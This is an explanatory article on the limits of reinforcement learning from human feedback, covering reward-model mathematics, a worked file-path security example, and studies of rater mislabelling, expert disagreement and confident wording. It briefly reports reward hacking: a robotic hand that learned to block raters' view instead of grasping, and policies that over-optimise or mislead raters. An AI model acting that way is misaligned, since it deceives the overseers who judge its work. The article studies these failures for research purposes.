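# Limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback: rater mistakes, errors spread across an answer, and answers beyond the rater's knowledge

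## How does human feedback train a model, and what does it ask of the rater?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers the model has written, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the original model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers first applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. It later became the main way to turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat among the systems trained with it.

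RLHF is attractive because judging an answer is easier than writing one. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but a person who could not write a good one will often recognise it next to a worse one. Relying on human judgement is also the method's weakness. Standard RLHF uses only the preferences of raters, people paid or asked to judge answers. It does not check whether an answer is true or safe, or whether code runs. Training therefore does not penalise faults that raters overlook, and it rewards habits that they wrongly like.

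### Collecting the labels

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen for their results on a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers to produce a starting model. The contractors then ranked answers from OpenAI's models, between four and nine at a time, on a set of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so ranking produces many comparisons quickly. Each comparison yields a label, which is a record that a rater judged one answer to a prompt better than another. The last stage of training used about 31,000 prompts and no labels, because the reward model scored the answers.

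A label holds very little information. Some companies have let raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of up to eight points. But training usually keeps only which answer won, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The winning answer may also be wrong, because a rater given two wrong answers picks the less bad one.

The meaning of "better" also depends on the rater's instructions. The InstructGPT contractors had to guess what each prompt's writer wanted, since the writer was usually a customer they never met. They put helpfulness to the user first while labelling training data, but for the final evaluations OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues admit was what the company really cared about.

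Collecting human feedback is expensive. Lambert considers a contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, small, and expects buyers to throw out a good part of the early batches for poor quality.

### One comparison, followed through the formulas

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. The example task was to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer checked whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir", so a file in a different folder called `/safedir_private` would also pass. A safer answer compares whole folder names, using Python's `commonpath` function.

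Suppose a model produces both versions, and a rater sees the `startswith` answer and the `commonpath` answer side by side. (The numbers below are only illustrative.) The standard treatment, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in full, begins with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

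Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $\succ$ means "beats". The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that measures how good answer $y$ is as a reply to $x$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding 10 to both rewards does not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap. Comparisons therefore can never reveal an answer's absolute reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

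Nobody observes $r$ directly. The reward model, usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single score, estimates it by minimising a loss over all the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, $D$ for the set of labelled comparisons, $y_w$ for the answer that won, $y_l$ for the answer that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the set. The loss is small when the reward model scores the winner well above the loser, and large when it scores the loser higher.

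Suppose the reward model initially scores the `startswith` answer 1.0 and the `commonpath` answer 0.4. It therefore predicts that the rater will choose `commonpath` with probability $\sigma(-0.6)$, about 35%. The rater notices the flaw in the `startswith` answer and chooses `commonpath`. The loss on this pair is $-\log 0.354$, or 1.04, and training reduces it by raising the chosen answer's score and lowering the other's. After enough pairs like this one, the scores might be 1.2 for `commonpath` and 0.2 for `startswith`. The predicted probability would then be 73% and the loss 0.31.

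Next comes the model that writes the answers, which reinforcement learning calls the policy. Training adjusts it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability for the starting model. In this formula $D$ supplies only prompts. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they part, and $\beta$ sets the price of parting. The penalty exists because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from. Without it, language models in RLHF often drift into nonsense that happens to score well, an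 extreme case of over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

In a simplified example with only these two answers, the starting model writes `startswith` 60% of the time and `commonpath` 40%, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Leaving the policy unchanged gives an average reward of 0.60 and no penalty. Always writing `commonpath` gives a reward of 1.20 and a penalty of 0.46, for a total of 0.74. The best policy is between these two. The general solution multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. In this example, the best policy writes `commonpath` 83% of the time, for a reward of 1.03, a penalty of 0.20 and a total of 0.83.

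Suppose the rater had missed the security hole and chosen `startswith`, perhaps because it is the more familiar idiom. With the two final scores swapped, the same calculation yields a policy that writes the insecure version 92% of the time, up from 60%. The loss would still fall and the reward would still rise as they should, so neither would reveal the mistake. In a real run, one bad label among tens of thousands has little effect, so the harm depends on how many raters make the same mistake.

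Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. It replaces $r_\phi(x,y)$ in the loss with $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ and trains the policy directly on that loss. It still uses the same labels, including the mistakes in them.

### What the rater needs

The rater needs at least three things for the calculation to produce a better model. One is time and attention. To find the flaw in the `startswith` answer, the rater has to read the line and then imagine a folder name that its author did not think of. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the research paper behind CriticGPT, contractors from ChatGPT's rater pool took a median of about 50 minutes per example to review code of this sort. Few employers will want to pay for that much time on every label,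 and Casper and colleagues observe that raters who earn a fixed sum per example have a reason to cut corners.

The rater must also see everything that matters to the judgment. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who saw only two-dimensional images. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, which the raters could not distinguish from grasping. The same problem arises with text when a rater reads a summary without the source document, or skims a long answer and judges only the part they remember.

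The rater must also know enough to judge the answer. The contractors McAleese and colleagues studied had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and look things up. Some still lacked knowledge the task required, for example about a particular software library.

The Bradley–Terry formula also assumes that all raters judge by the same scale, because it has a single $r$. Liu and colleagues note that real raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring these differences can bias the estimated reward. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons from four fifths of their raters, the models predicted those raters' choices 72% of the time and the remaining raters' choices 70% of the time. So the models had learned something that carried over to new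 raters. The agreement rate doesn't show whether the contractors disagreed on the other 27% because of mistakes or differences of taste.

### Three failures and their names

In June 2024, OpenAI described a limitation of RLHF. It said that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its remaining mistakes become subtler and harder for raters to spot, and that models' answers may come to exceed the knowledge of any person who could give feedback. OpenAI then listed four limitations of CriticGPT, the model it proposed to help raters. CriticGPT was trained on rather short answers. Models report faults that don't exist, and raters sometimes mislabel an answer after reading such a report. CriticGPT dealt with errors that a person can point to in one place, but some real mistakes are spread across many parts of an answer. Finally, some tasks are so complex that even an expert with a model's help may be unable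 to judge the result.

OpenAI was therefore writing about raters who already had an AI critic to help them. The same failures occur without a critic, and they need precise names that cover both cases.

The simplest problem is mislabelling, where the rater could have judged the pair correctly but did not. Such mistakes do the most harm when they lean in one direction. A random label error is unrelated to the features of the answer, as when the rater is tired or clicks the wrong button. If raters err at random on one pair in five, they still choose the better answer in about 800 of 1,000 comparisons, and the mistakes average out. A systematic label error recurs with some feature of the answer, such as a confident tone. If raters reliably mistake confidence for correctness, collecting more labels repeats the mistake, and the reward model learns to reward confidence. Researchers count both kinds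 of error by comparing raters' labels with gold labels, which a study treats as correct because they come from experts, tests or an answer key, though they can also be wrong.

Other failures depend on where the error is. The hole in the `startswith` answer is a single-point error, because quoting one line is enough to show it. A distributed error can't be shown by quoting any single line. For example, in a longer program, one function might check the path, another might later replace it with a path from a settings file, and a third might open whatever it receives. Each function looks fine alone, and the hole appears only when someone reads them together. Many small mistakes that add up to a misleading answer are also a distributed error, as is an omission, since there is no line to quote. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that real bugs can be spread over many lines and say they did not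 investigate this case.

The last problem is the knowledge gap, where judging an answer takes knowledge that the model has and the rater lacks. A rater who doesn't know that `/safedir_private` passes a `startswith` check for `/safedir` may study the line for an hour and still approve it. A better-informed rater would help where more care would not, but the problem becomes hard when no such rater exists.

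### Which problems better practice could solve

In 2023, Casper and colleagues classified problems with RLHF as tractable or fundamental. They call a problem tractable if better practice could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. They list six tractable problems and four fundamental ones for the human feedback stage.

| Problem | Class | Reason |
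|---|---|---|
| Finding representative raters and getting good work from them | Tractable | Better selection and training |
| Raters with harmful biases or opinions | Tractable | Better selection and training |
| Raters who corrupt the data on purpose | Tractable | Better selection and quality checks |
| Simple mistakes from lack of time, attention or care | Tractable | Better working conditions and quality checks |
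| Raters who see only part of the situation | Tractable | Show raters everything the policy observes |
| Bias in which examples people label | Tractable | Better curation of the data |
| Tasks too hard for people to judge | Fundamental | Human intelligence is limited |
| Answers that mislead the rater | Fundamental | People remain fallible, especially when training rewards whatever gets past them |
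| Cost against quality | Fundamental | Good and varied examples take more effort |
| Rich feedback against quick feedback | Fundamental | Fuller judgements take more effort |

Choosing quick feedback over rich feedback can reverse a ranking. Casper and colleagues imagine one kind of answer that raters always value at 1, and another that they value at 10 when they notice its merit, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. By the raters' own scores, the second kind averages 4. But it loses 60% of comparisons, so a reward model that learns only from which answer won will rank it below the first.

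The survey says that the line between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp. It calls its entry on simple mistakes marginal, because nobody can eliminate them entirely. Calling a cost trade-off fundamental also seems odd, since every kind of skilled work has one. The classification is still useful for the failures above, because it treats ordinary mislabelling as tractable and the knowledge gap as fundamental. It has no separate entry for errors spread across an answer. A rater with unlimited time could find some of these, and the survey notes that a rater short of time or attention may in effect see only part of the answer. No reader could find the others once the answer is long enough. McAleese and colleagues also call the limits of human evaluation fundamental, but they cite this same survey for the claim, so their paper is not independent support for it.

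### Human comparisons in 2025 and 2026

In the InstructGPT recipe, the whole reward came from human comparisons. Recent technical reports describe a mixture of reward sources. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a language model of the same name whose reinforcement learning uses two kinds of reward. When an answer can be checked, the model trains on verifiable rewards. Programmed rules score logic, code and instruction-following, and another model verifies answers in science and mathematics. When an answer can't be checked, a reward model reasons in text and estimates the chance that the answer beats a fixed reference answer. The developers trained that reward model on preference pairs, with a loss much like the one above.

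*GLM-5* (2026) combines rule-based rewards with two kinds of reward model. It also uses answers written by human experts as examples of style and quality, because training on model-written text alone tends to make a model wordy and formulaic. *AgentOmnia* (2026), on training models to carry out tasks as agents, describes rewards from fixed rules and from AI graders that follow a rubric, a written list of criteria. Both kinds of reward are either 0 or 1, and an AI grader takes over when a rule-based check fails to run.

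Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no developer has released an open model with both its full human preference data and an account of how they collected it.

AI graders can still depend on human raters. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that writes a grading rubric for each research question. The model earns part of its reward when its rubric ranks a report that people preferred above one they rejected, and this is the only part of the reward that rests directly on human comparisons of reports. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) finds a similar dependence in graders that write a critique before giving a verdict. Developers typically train these graders to reach the verdict in the preference label, and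 the paper disputes the common hope that rewarding correct verdicts is enough to teach sound critiques. Where those labels come from people, a rater who approves the `startswith` answer trains the grader to do the same.

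## How often do raters mislabel answers, and why?

Counting mislabelled answers requires knowing the right labels, and for most RLHF training data nobody knows them. It is much easier to measure agreement, the share of answer pairs on which two raters chose the same answer. High agreement does not guarantee high accuracy, which is the share of labels that match a gold label.

### Raters can agree and all be wrong

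Suppose three raters judge ten pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one wrong one. All three always pick the answer that sounds more confident, which is correct in six pairs and wrong in four. The raters agree on every pair but are right 60% of the time.

Raters on a second panel ignore tone, but each mislabels one pair in five at random, so each is right 80% of the time. Two of them agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2), which happens 68% of the time. An employer who chose the panel with the higher agreement would choose the less accurate one.

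The rate at which two raters agree sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. If they disagree about a pair that has one correct answer, exactly one of them is wrong. Two raters who disagree on 27 of 100 such pairs therefore make at least 27 mistakes between them, so their average accuracy can't exceed 86.5%. The agreement rate doesn't set a useful lower limit, because both raters may be wrong wherever they agree.

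The early RLHF papers reported agreement rates, such as 73% among the InstructGPT contractors. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported about 63% agreement between Anthropic researchers and the crowdworkers who labelled the company's data. The two figures aren't directly comparable because only the first measures agreement among raters.

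Converting these figures into accuracies requires strong assumptions. If every pair had one right answer and all raters erred independently and equally often, 73% agreement would mean that each rater was right about 84% of the time. Anthropic's 63% agreement would mean about 75% accuracy if researchers and crowdworkers were equally fallible, and 63% for the crowdworkers if the researchers were always right. But many of the real comparisons were partly matters of taste and had no single right answer.

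### Checking the raters' work

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, came closer to measuring accuracy. They had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Crowdworkers then marked each answer for several kinds of error. The instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so the crowdworkers could have found many of the factual errors.

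In a first experiment, the crowdworkers agreed fairly well. Hosking and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. AC1 was 0.94 for whether an answer refused the request and 0.64 for whether it contained a factual error.

In a second experiment, the three researchers checked 300 answers themselves and treated their own labels as correct. They also varied the style of the answers by giving the model an instruction that the crowdworkers never saw. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

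| Style the model was told to use | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex, technical words | 4.4% | 18.6% |

With no style instruction, the crowdworkers reported about one factual error for every five the researchers found. This detection rate was very low, even though agreement in the first experiment had been fair. That is unsurprising when errors are uncommon and hard to see, because raters who all tick "no error" by default will agree most of the time.

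The exact ratio is not very reliable. If the 300 answers were spread evenly over five styles, each style had about 60, so 20.3% is only about 12 answers. The researchers also knew what they expected to find, and they acknowledge that their marks were not strictly unbiased. Their way of combining marks may also have widened the gap. In the first experiment, they collected four marks per answer and kept the most common one, and they describe the second set-up as similar. An error that only one of four crowdworkers noticed would therefore not be counted. Still, these problems can't easily explain a difference as large as that between 4% and 20%.

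A rater may also notice a false statement and still prefer the answer that contains it. A separate group of crowdworkers scored the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals lowered these scores the most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

### The ChatGPT answers that raters called "flawless"

Crowdworkers in an experiment may be less careful than the contractors who label a company's real training data. McAleese and colleagues checked the contractors' work directly. They had CriticGPT critique a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of them on tasks other than coding. When a critique described a possible problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer confirmed a problem from the critique that substantially lowered the answer's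 rating. In a separate replication, second raters without critiques gave "flawless" answers similarly low scores only 6% of the time.

The 24% and 6% figures come from differently selected answers, so they don't show that critiques make raters four times as good at finding mistakes. The 24% is a share of the answers that CriticGPT had flagged as suspicious, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers that no critic had filtered.

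If the critic alleges a problem in 250 of 1,000 "flawless" answers and reviewers confirm 24% of those, they find 60 flawed answers, or 6% of the thousand, which is as many as an unaided second rater would have found. If the critic alleges a problem in 500, reviewers confirm 120, twice as many. McAleese and colleagues don't report how often CriticGPT alleged a problem, so their two percentages don't show how much it improved on an unaided second rater. Part of the difference between 24% and 6% would appear even if reviewers learned nothing from the critiques and were merely directed to the worse answers.

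Neither figure is strictly an error rate, because nobody had verified labels to compare the ratings with. Reviewers who read a critique may have accepted a fault described in the critique but absent from the answer. Second raters without a critique may have missed the same faults as the first rater, and some of their low scores may have been mistakes.

The re-check shows that one contractor rating an answer "flawless" is weak evidence that it has no serious fault. McAleese and colleagues count hundreds of errors found this way in real ChatGPT training data. Even at the lower figure, the next reviewer would give a much worse rating to about 60 in every 1,000 top-rated answers.

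### When three psychiatrists score the same replies

Experts might label answers more accurately, since they know the subject and care about the outcome. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, examined how far experts agree about AI replies to people with mental-health problems. They wrote synthetic messages that varied in clinical severity and in how openly they described symptoms, and collected 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists, who did not know which model had written each reply, scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm. They first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing their disagreements.

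The main measure was the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies. Researchers commonly call a value below 0.40 poor. For a single psychiatrist, the correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors. With all the factors pooled it was 0.269, so about 73% of the variation came from differences between the raters and other noise.

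The psychiatrists disagreed somewhat more on dangerous subjects. On average, a psychiatrist's score differed from the mean of the three psychiatrists' scores by 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, and by 0.46 points for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale.

Jafari and colleagues think these disagreements are mostly differences of judgement rather than mistakes. Their best evidence concerns "boundaries", the factor with the lowest reliability, which covers how clearly a reply conveys the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2, while another, Rater A, spread scores over 3, 4 and 5. Of the 170 replies that Rater A scored 4, Rater C gave 163 a 2.

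Interviews afterwards explained the pattern. Rater C gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Both standards are reasonable, and both raters applied theirs consistently. Calling either rater mistaken would require a gold label for what an AI should say about itself.

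Jafari and colleagues conclude that more discussion would not remove such disagreements, except by making someone give up a defensible view. This seems too strong for the boundaries factor. If the rubric stated whether an explicit reminder is necessary, the two raters' scores would probably be much closer. This would settle the question by decree, but employers give raters such instructions all the time.

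No psychiatrist scored the same reply twice, so the study cannot separate a rater's stable opinions from slips and changes of mood. The paper is inconsistent about its harm scales. It first defines 5 as the best score on every factor, but later treats Rater C's high harm scores as a sign that this rater saw the most danger. If the first definition is right, Rater C saw the least danger, which fits poorly with the paper's description of Rater C as uniformly strict. Reliability was poor (0.204) on correctness, where a psychiatrist can be wrong about the clinical evidence, and the interviews do not show how much of the disagreement was error.

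The figures may also exaggerate the problem for RLHF. This form of the intraclass correlation counts it as disagreement when one rater is consistently stricter than another. But standard reward models learn from comparisons, and a strict rater and a lenient one can still rank two replies in the same order. Some of the problem remains, because a rater who gives nearly everything a 2 provides almost no ranking on that factor.

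Jafari and colleagues complain that major RLHF papers rarely report how reliable their raters were. Without those figures, nobody outside the company that collected the labels can tell whether raters were careful or careless, or whether they disagreed because of their values.

### Little time and shallow reading

Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked for errors. Their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read the request and both answers, check each for seven kinds of error, and look up any facts they doubted.

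Hosking and colleagues planted answers that belonged to a different request, and the crowdworkers rated these lower than the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. The crowdworkers were therefore not clicking at random. They read closely enough to see whether an answer fitted its question, though checking whether it was true would have taken longer.

The crowdworkers also missed errors that they needed no outside knowledge to spot. The researchers found that 15.2% of the ordinary answers misrepresented information in the request, which was on the screen, but the crowdworkers marked this in only 5.0%. An attention check that catches only the most careless raters will not prevent such oversights.

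Contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues spent about 50 minutes on each example and still missed many planted bugs that a model caught. The researchers ranked short reviews as the main reason, since contractors made fewer comments when they had no help from a model. They ranked lack of knowledge second and the difficulty of the bugs third. They based this ranking on their impression from reading the reviews and did not test it.

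They also had contractors choose which of two solutions to a competitive programming problem was correct, with 20 minutes per pair and no way to run the code. Accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. No group was given more time, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes the time limit caused.

Skimming is harder to document because studies record what raters conclude but seldom how they read. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) offer some indirect evidence in *Plausibility as Failure*. Three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds, using 23 prompts in total. In one prompt, a user wanted to see the cherry blossom in Japan but could only travel in mid-May. LeChat recommended three festivals held at other times of year, and mentioned only at the end that the blossom is usually over by mid-May. Oliveira and colleagues report that the evaluators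 rarely objected to misplaced information of this kind. They suggest that the evaluators, like the chatbots, were matching keywords. An answer that named the right places and institutions seemed relevant, whether or not its claims were consistent.

These evaluators were academics on the research team, and they knew the project was about errors. That makes their oversights more striking, but three people from one team are a poor basis for estimating how often raters skim, and Oliveira and colleagues don't offer an estimate.

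### Assertive wording

The strongest evidence about tone comes from Hosking and colleagues, who instructed models to answer either cautiously or assertively. The researchers found factual errors in 12.5% of the cautious answers and 24.6% of the assertive ones, while crowdworkers found them in 7.1% and 2.2%. The crowdworkers' labels were therefore systematically wrong, because they rated the less accurate group of answers as more accurate.

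The comparison is imperfect because an instruction to sound uncertain changes an answer's content as well as its tone. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims. But a difference in content cannot easily explain why the two groups' counts moved in opposite directions. Assertive wording also seemed to hide faults other than factual errors, such as repetition, which the researchers found in 10.5% of the assertive answers and the crowdworkers found in 1.2%.

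Raters' overall scores followed the same pattern. Quality and assertiveness scores had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show which causes which, since raters may see good answers as more assertive.

Difficult vocabulary had a weaker effect. Answers in complex language scored somewhat higher for quality, but the crowdworkers found about as many factual errors in them as in answers written for a child. The researchers found fewer errors in the complex answers. So this experiment is not evidence that long words alone make false statements more believable.

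### Length and the number of references

A longer answer gives the rater more to check and often gets a better score. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. Some of this preference is legitimate, since a fuller answer is often more useful.

Raters can mislabel answers when they take length as a sign of reliability. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), cited by Oliveira and colleagues, found that people trust longer answers more even when those answers are less accurate. Kabir and colleagues (2023), cited by Hosking and colleagues, found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions contained errors, yet people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference to ChatGPT's wordy and chatty style.

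References can have the same effect. Oliveira and colleagues asked four chatbots about the rights of passengers whose bus is late. Gemini wrote 1,551 words and LeChat wrote 386, but Gemini was not correspondingly more informative. Its references looked impressive but were weak, and the evaluators did not always criticise them. Across the rounds of evaluation, they tended to judge credibility by how many sources an answer cited, and they had no consistent method for checking whether the sources existed or supported the claims.

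In another case, the researchers asked Gemini about a UNESCO charter on AI education that they had made up. Gemini correctly replied that the charter did not exist, but then listed changes that UNESCO had supposedly made in this field. None of the evaluators reported the problem.

### Unclear instructions

When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers answers paired with the wrong request, the crowdworkers rightly marked them as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them. Changing the request doesn't make a true statement false, and the instructions told the crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an early impression of the whole answer and let it influence each separate judgement.

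The evaluators in Oliveira and colleagues' study mixed up criteria in the same way, for example treating correctness as depth or relevance as consistency. When they judged the relevance of an answer about a train journey, one gave it the lowest score because it contained no actual timetable. Another had much the same complaint but gave it a middling score, and the third gave it the highest score without comment. The first two seem to have noticed the same fault but disagreed about how much it should lower the score.

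Raters agree more on narrower questions. McAleese and colleagues had contractors compare critiques of code and answer questions about each. The contractors agreed much more often on whether a critique mentioned a particular bug described on the form than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Their agreement on which of two critiques was better overall was low for ordinary code with poor ratings. It was higher for code with a known bug and a written description of it, but nobody has such a description in advance outside an experiment.

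### Missing knowledge

Another programmer could have filled the gaps in these contractors' knowledge of Python libraries. Better assignment of tasks could prevent the mislabelling that such gaps cause, provided raters admit when they have difficulty. The contractors could decline any task, but they declined only 4%, usually because the task was broken or not in English. Raters who don't know a library may also not realize that they need to look something up.

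Such a rater cannot tell correct use of the library from plausible misuse, and will probably judge the answer by what they do understand, such as tone, tidiness and length. Lack of knowledge can therefore cause one of the systematic errors described above.

### What voting, training and better recruitment can fix

The simplest remedy is to have more people rate each answer. If each rater is right 80% of the time and errs independently, the majority of three is right about 90% of the time, and the majority of five 94%. This works very well for random label errors, but it costs three or five times as much.

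Majority voting doesn't help if every rater always picks the confident answer. If that answer is right 60% of the time, so is the majority. Voting makes raters less likely to catch faults that most of them overlook. If each of three raters independently has a 30% chance of spotting a false statement, the majority will spot it only 22% of the time. Treating an answer as faulty when any one of the three objects would catch the statement 66% of the time, but it would also accept every false alarm.

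Averaging scores has similar limits. The three psychiatrists' average score had a reliability of 0.525, up from 0.269 for one psychiatrist alone. By the standard formula that links the two figures, reaching 0.75, the usual threshold for "excellent", would take nine psychiatrists overall and 32 on the boundaries factor. Another nine psychiatrists would then arrive at much the same average score, but it could still be wrong. Jafari and colleagues point out that the average of two clinical standards may match no clinician's view, and regard averaging as a policy choice.

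Training raters can change what they pay attention to. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, one group checked the answers for specific errors before giving an overall score, and its overall scores tracked those errors more closely than the scores of a group given no list. A checklist is easy to add, and it probably makes labels depend less on how appealing an answer sounds. But it directs attention only to the listed faults and doesn't help raters recognise them.

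Jafari and colleagues worry that longer training, with extended discussion, would lead experts to conform to one another, raising agreement without improving accuracy. Supervision has the same problem, because a supervisor who shares the raters' habits will approve their mistakes. Supervisors also usually check only part of the work. In McAleese and colleagues' comparisons of critiques, a more experienced checker reviewed a median of 14% of each contractor's tasks.

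Recruiting experts helps most when a question has a definite answer that experts know. Hosking and colleagues suggest using a selected pool of trained raters with good incentives, or having several raters label each answer and combining their labels more carefully. They expect this to solve only part of the problem, and they did not test it. Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators were impressed by length and references despite their expertise in research, and experts in psychiatry did not share a common standard.

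When raters differ because they hold different standards, Jafari and colleagues would stop merging their labels. They propose that experts state their clinical approach before they begin, and that developers keep each score together with the approach behind it. Developers would then combine scores only on factors where experts agree well enough, and would send the most disputed cases to a person for review. This preserves information that averaging loses. But developers could no longer train on a single reward $r$ and let averaging settle the choice between standards, so someone would have to decide whether the model should follow Rater A or Rater C.

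## What do wrong labels do to the trained model?

Developers usually pool many raters' labels, including the wrong ones, and fit one reward model to them all. Only random mistakes average out, but both random and systematic mistakes change the reward model and the policy trained on it.

### Random errors weaken a preference but don't reverse it

Suppose raters who made no slips would choose answer A over answer B with probability $p$, and that a share $e$ of all labels then flips at random. A label in favour of A can arise in two ways. Either the rater preferred A and the label survived, or the rater preferred B and the label flipped. The observed rate is therefore

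$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $e = 0.2$, the observed rate is 0.62, so A still wins most comparisons. Subtracting one half from both sides shows why:

$$p_{\text{obs}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

The flips multiply A's lead over an even split by $1-2e$, which is 0.6 here, so a lead of 20 percentage points shrinks to 12. As long as fewer than half the labels flip, the better answer stays ahead.

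A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. Chance variation in an observed share falls with the square root of the number of labels, so if a fraction $e$ of labels is flipped, detecting a slight preference takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels as it would with no flips. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, 6.25 times at 30%, and 25 times at 40%. At 50%, the labels contain no information.

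Flipped labels affect the policy even if labels are unlimited. In the file-path example, the reward model scored the safe `commonpath` answer 1.0 above the insecure one, and the best policy wrote it 83% of the time, up from 40% before training. If 20% of the labels flip, the observed preference for `commonpath` drops from 73% to 64% and the fitted reward gap from 1.0 to 0.57, so the best policy writes the safe version only 68% of the time. The developer could undo this by lowering $\beta$, the weight on the penalty for departing from the starting model, but that would also make it easier for the policy to exploit other errors in the reward.

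### More labels make a systematic error firmer

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one wrong, and mislabel 200 of the pairs, an overall error rate of 20%. In 300 of the pairs, the wrong answer sounds more confident. If the raters' mistakes are random, about 60 fall among those 300 pairs, and raters still prefer the correct answer in about 80% of them. If they instead make all 200 mistakes when the wrong answer sounds more confident, they prefer the wrong answer in two thirds of the 300 pairs.

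A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the 300 pairs in the second case puts the confident wrong answer ahead by $\log 2$, or 0.69, with a margin of error of about 0.24. Ten times as many labels from the same raters would shrink the margin of error to 0.08 but leave the lead at 0.69. Testing on held-out labels from the same raters won't reveal the problem, because a reward model that has learned to favour confidence will predict those labels well.

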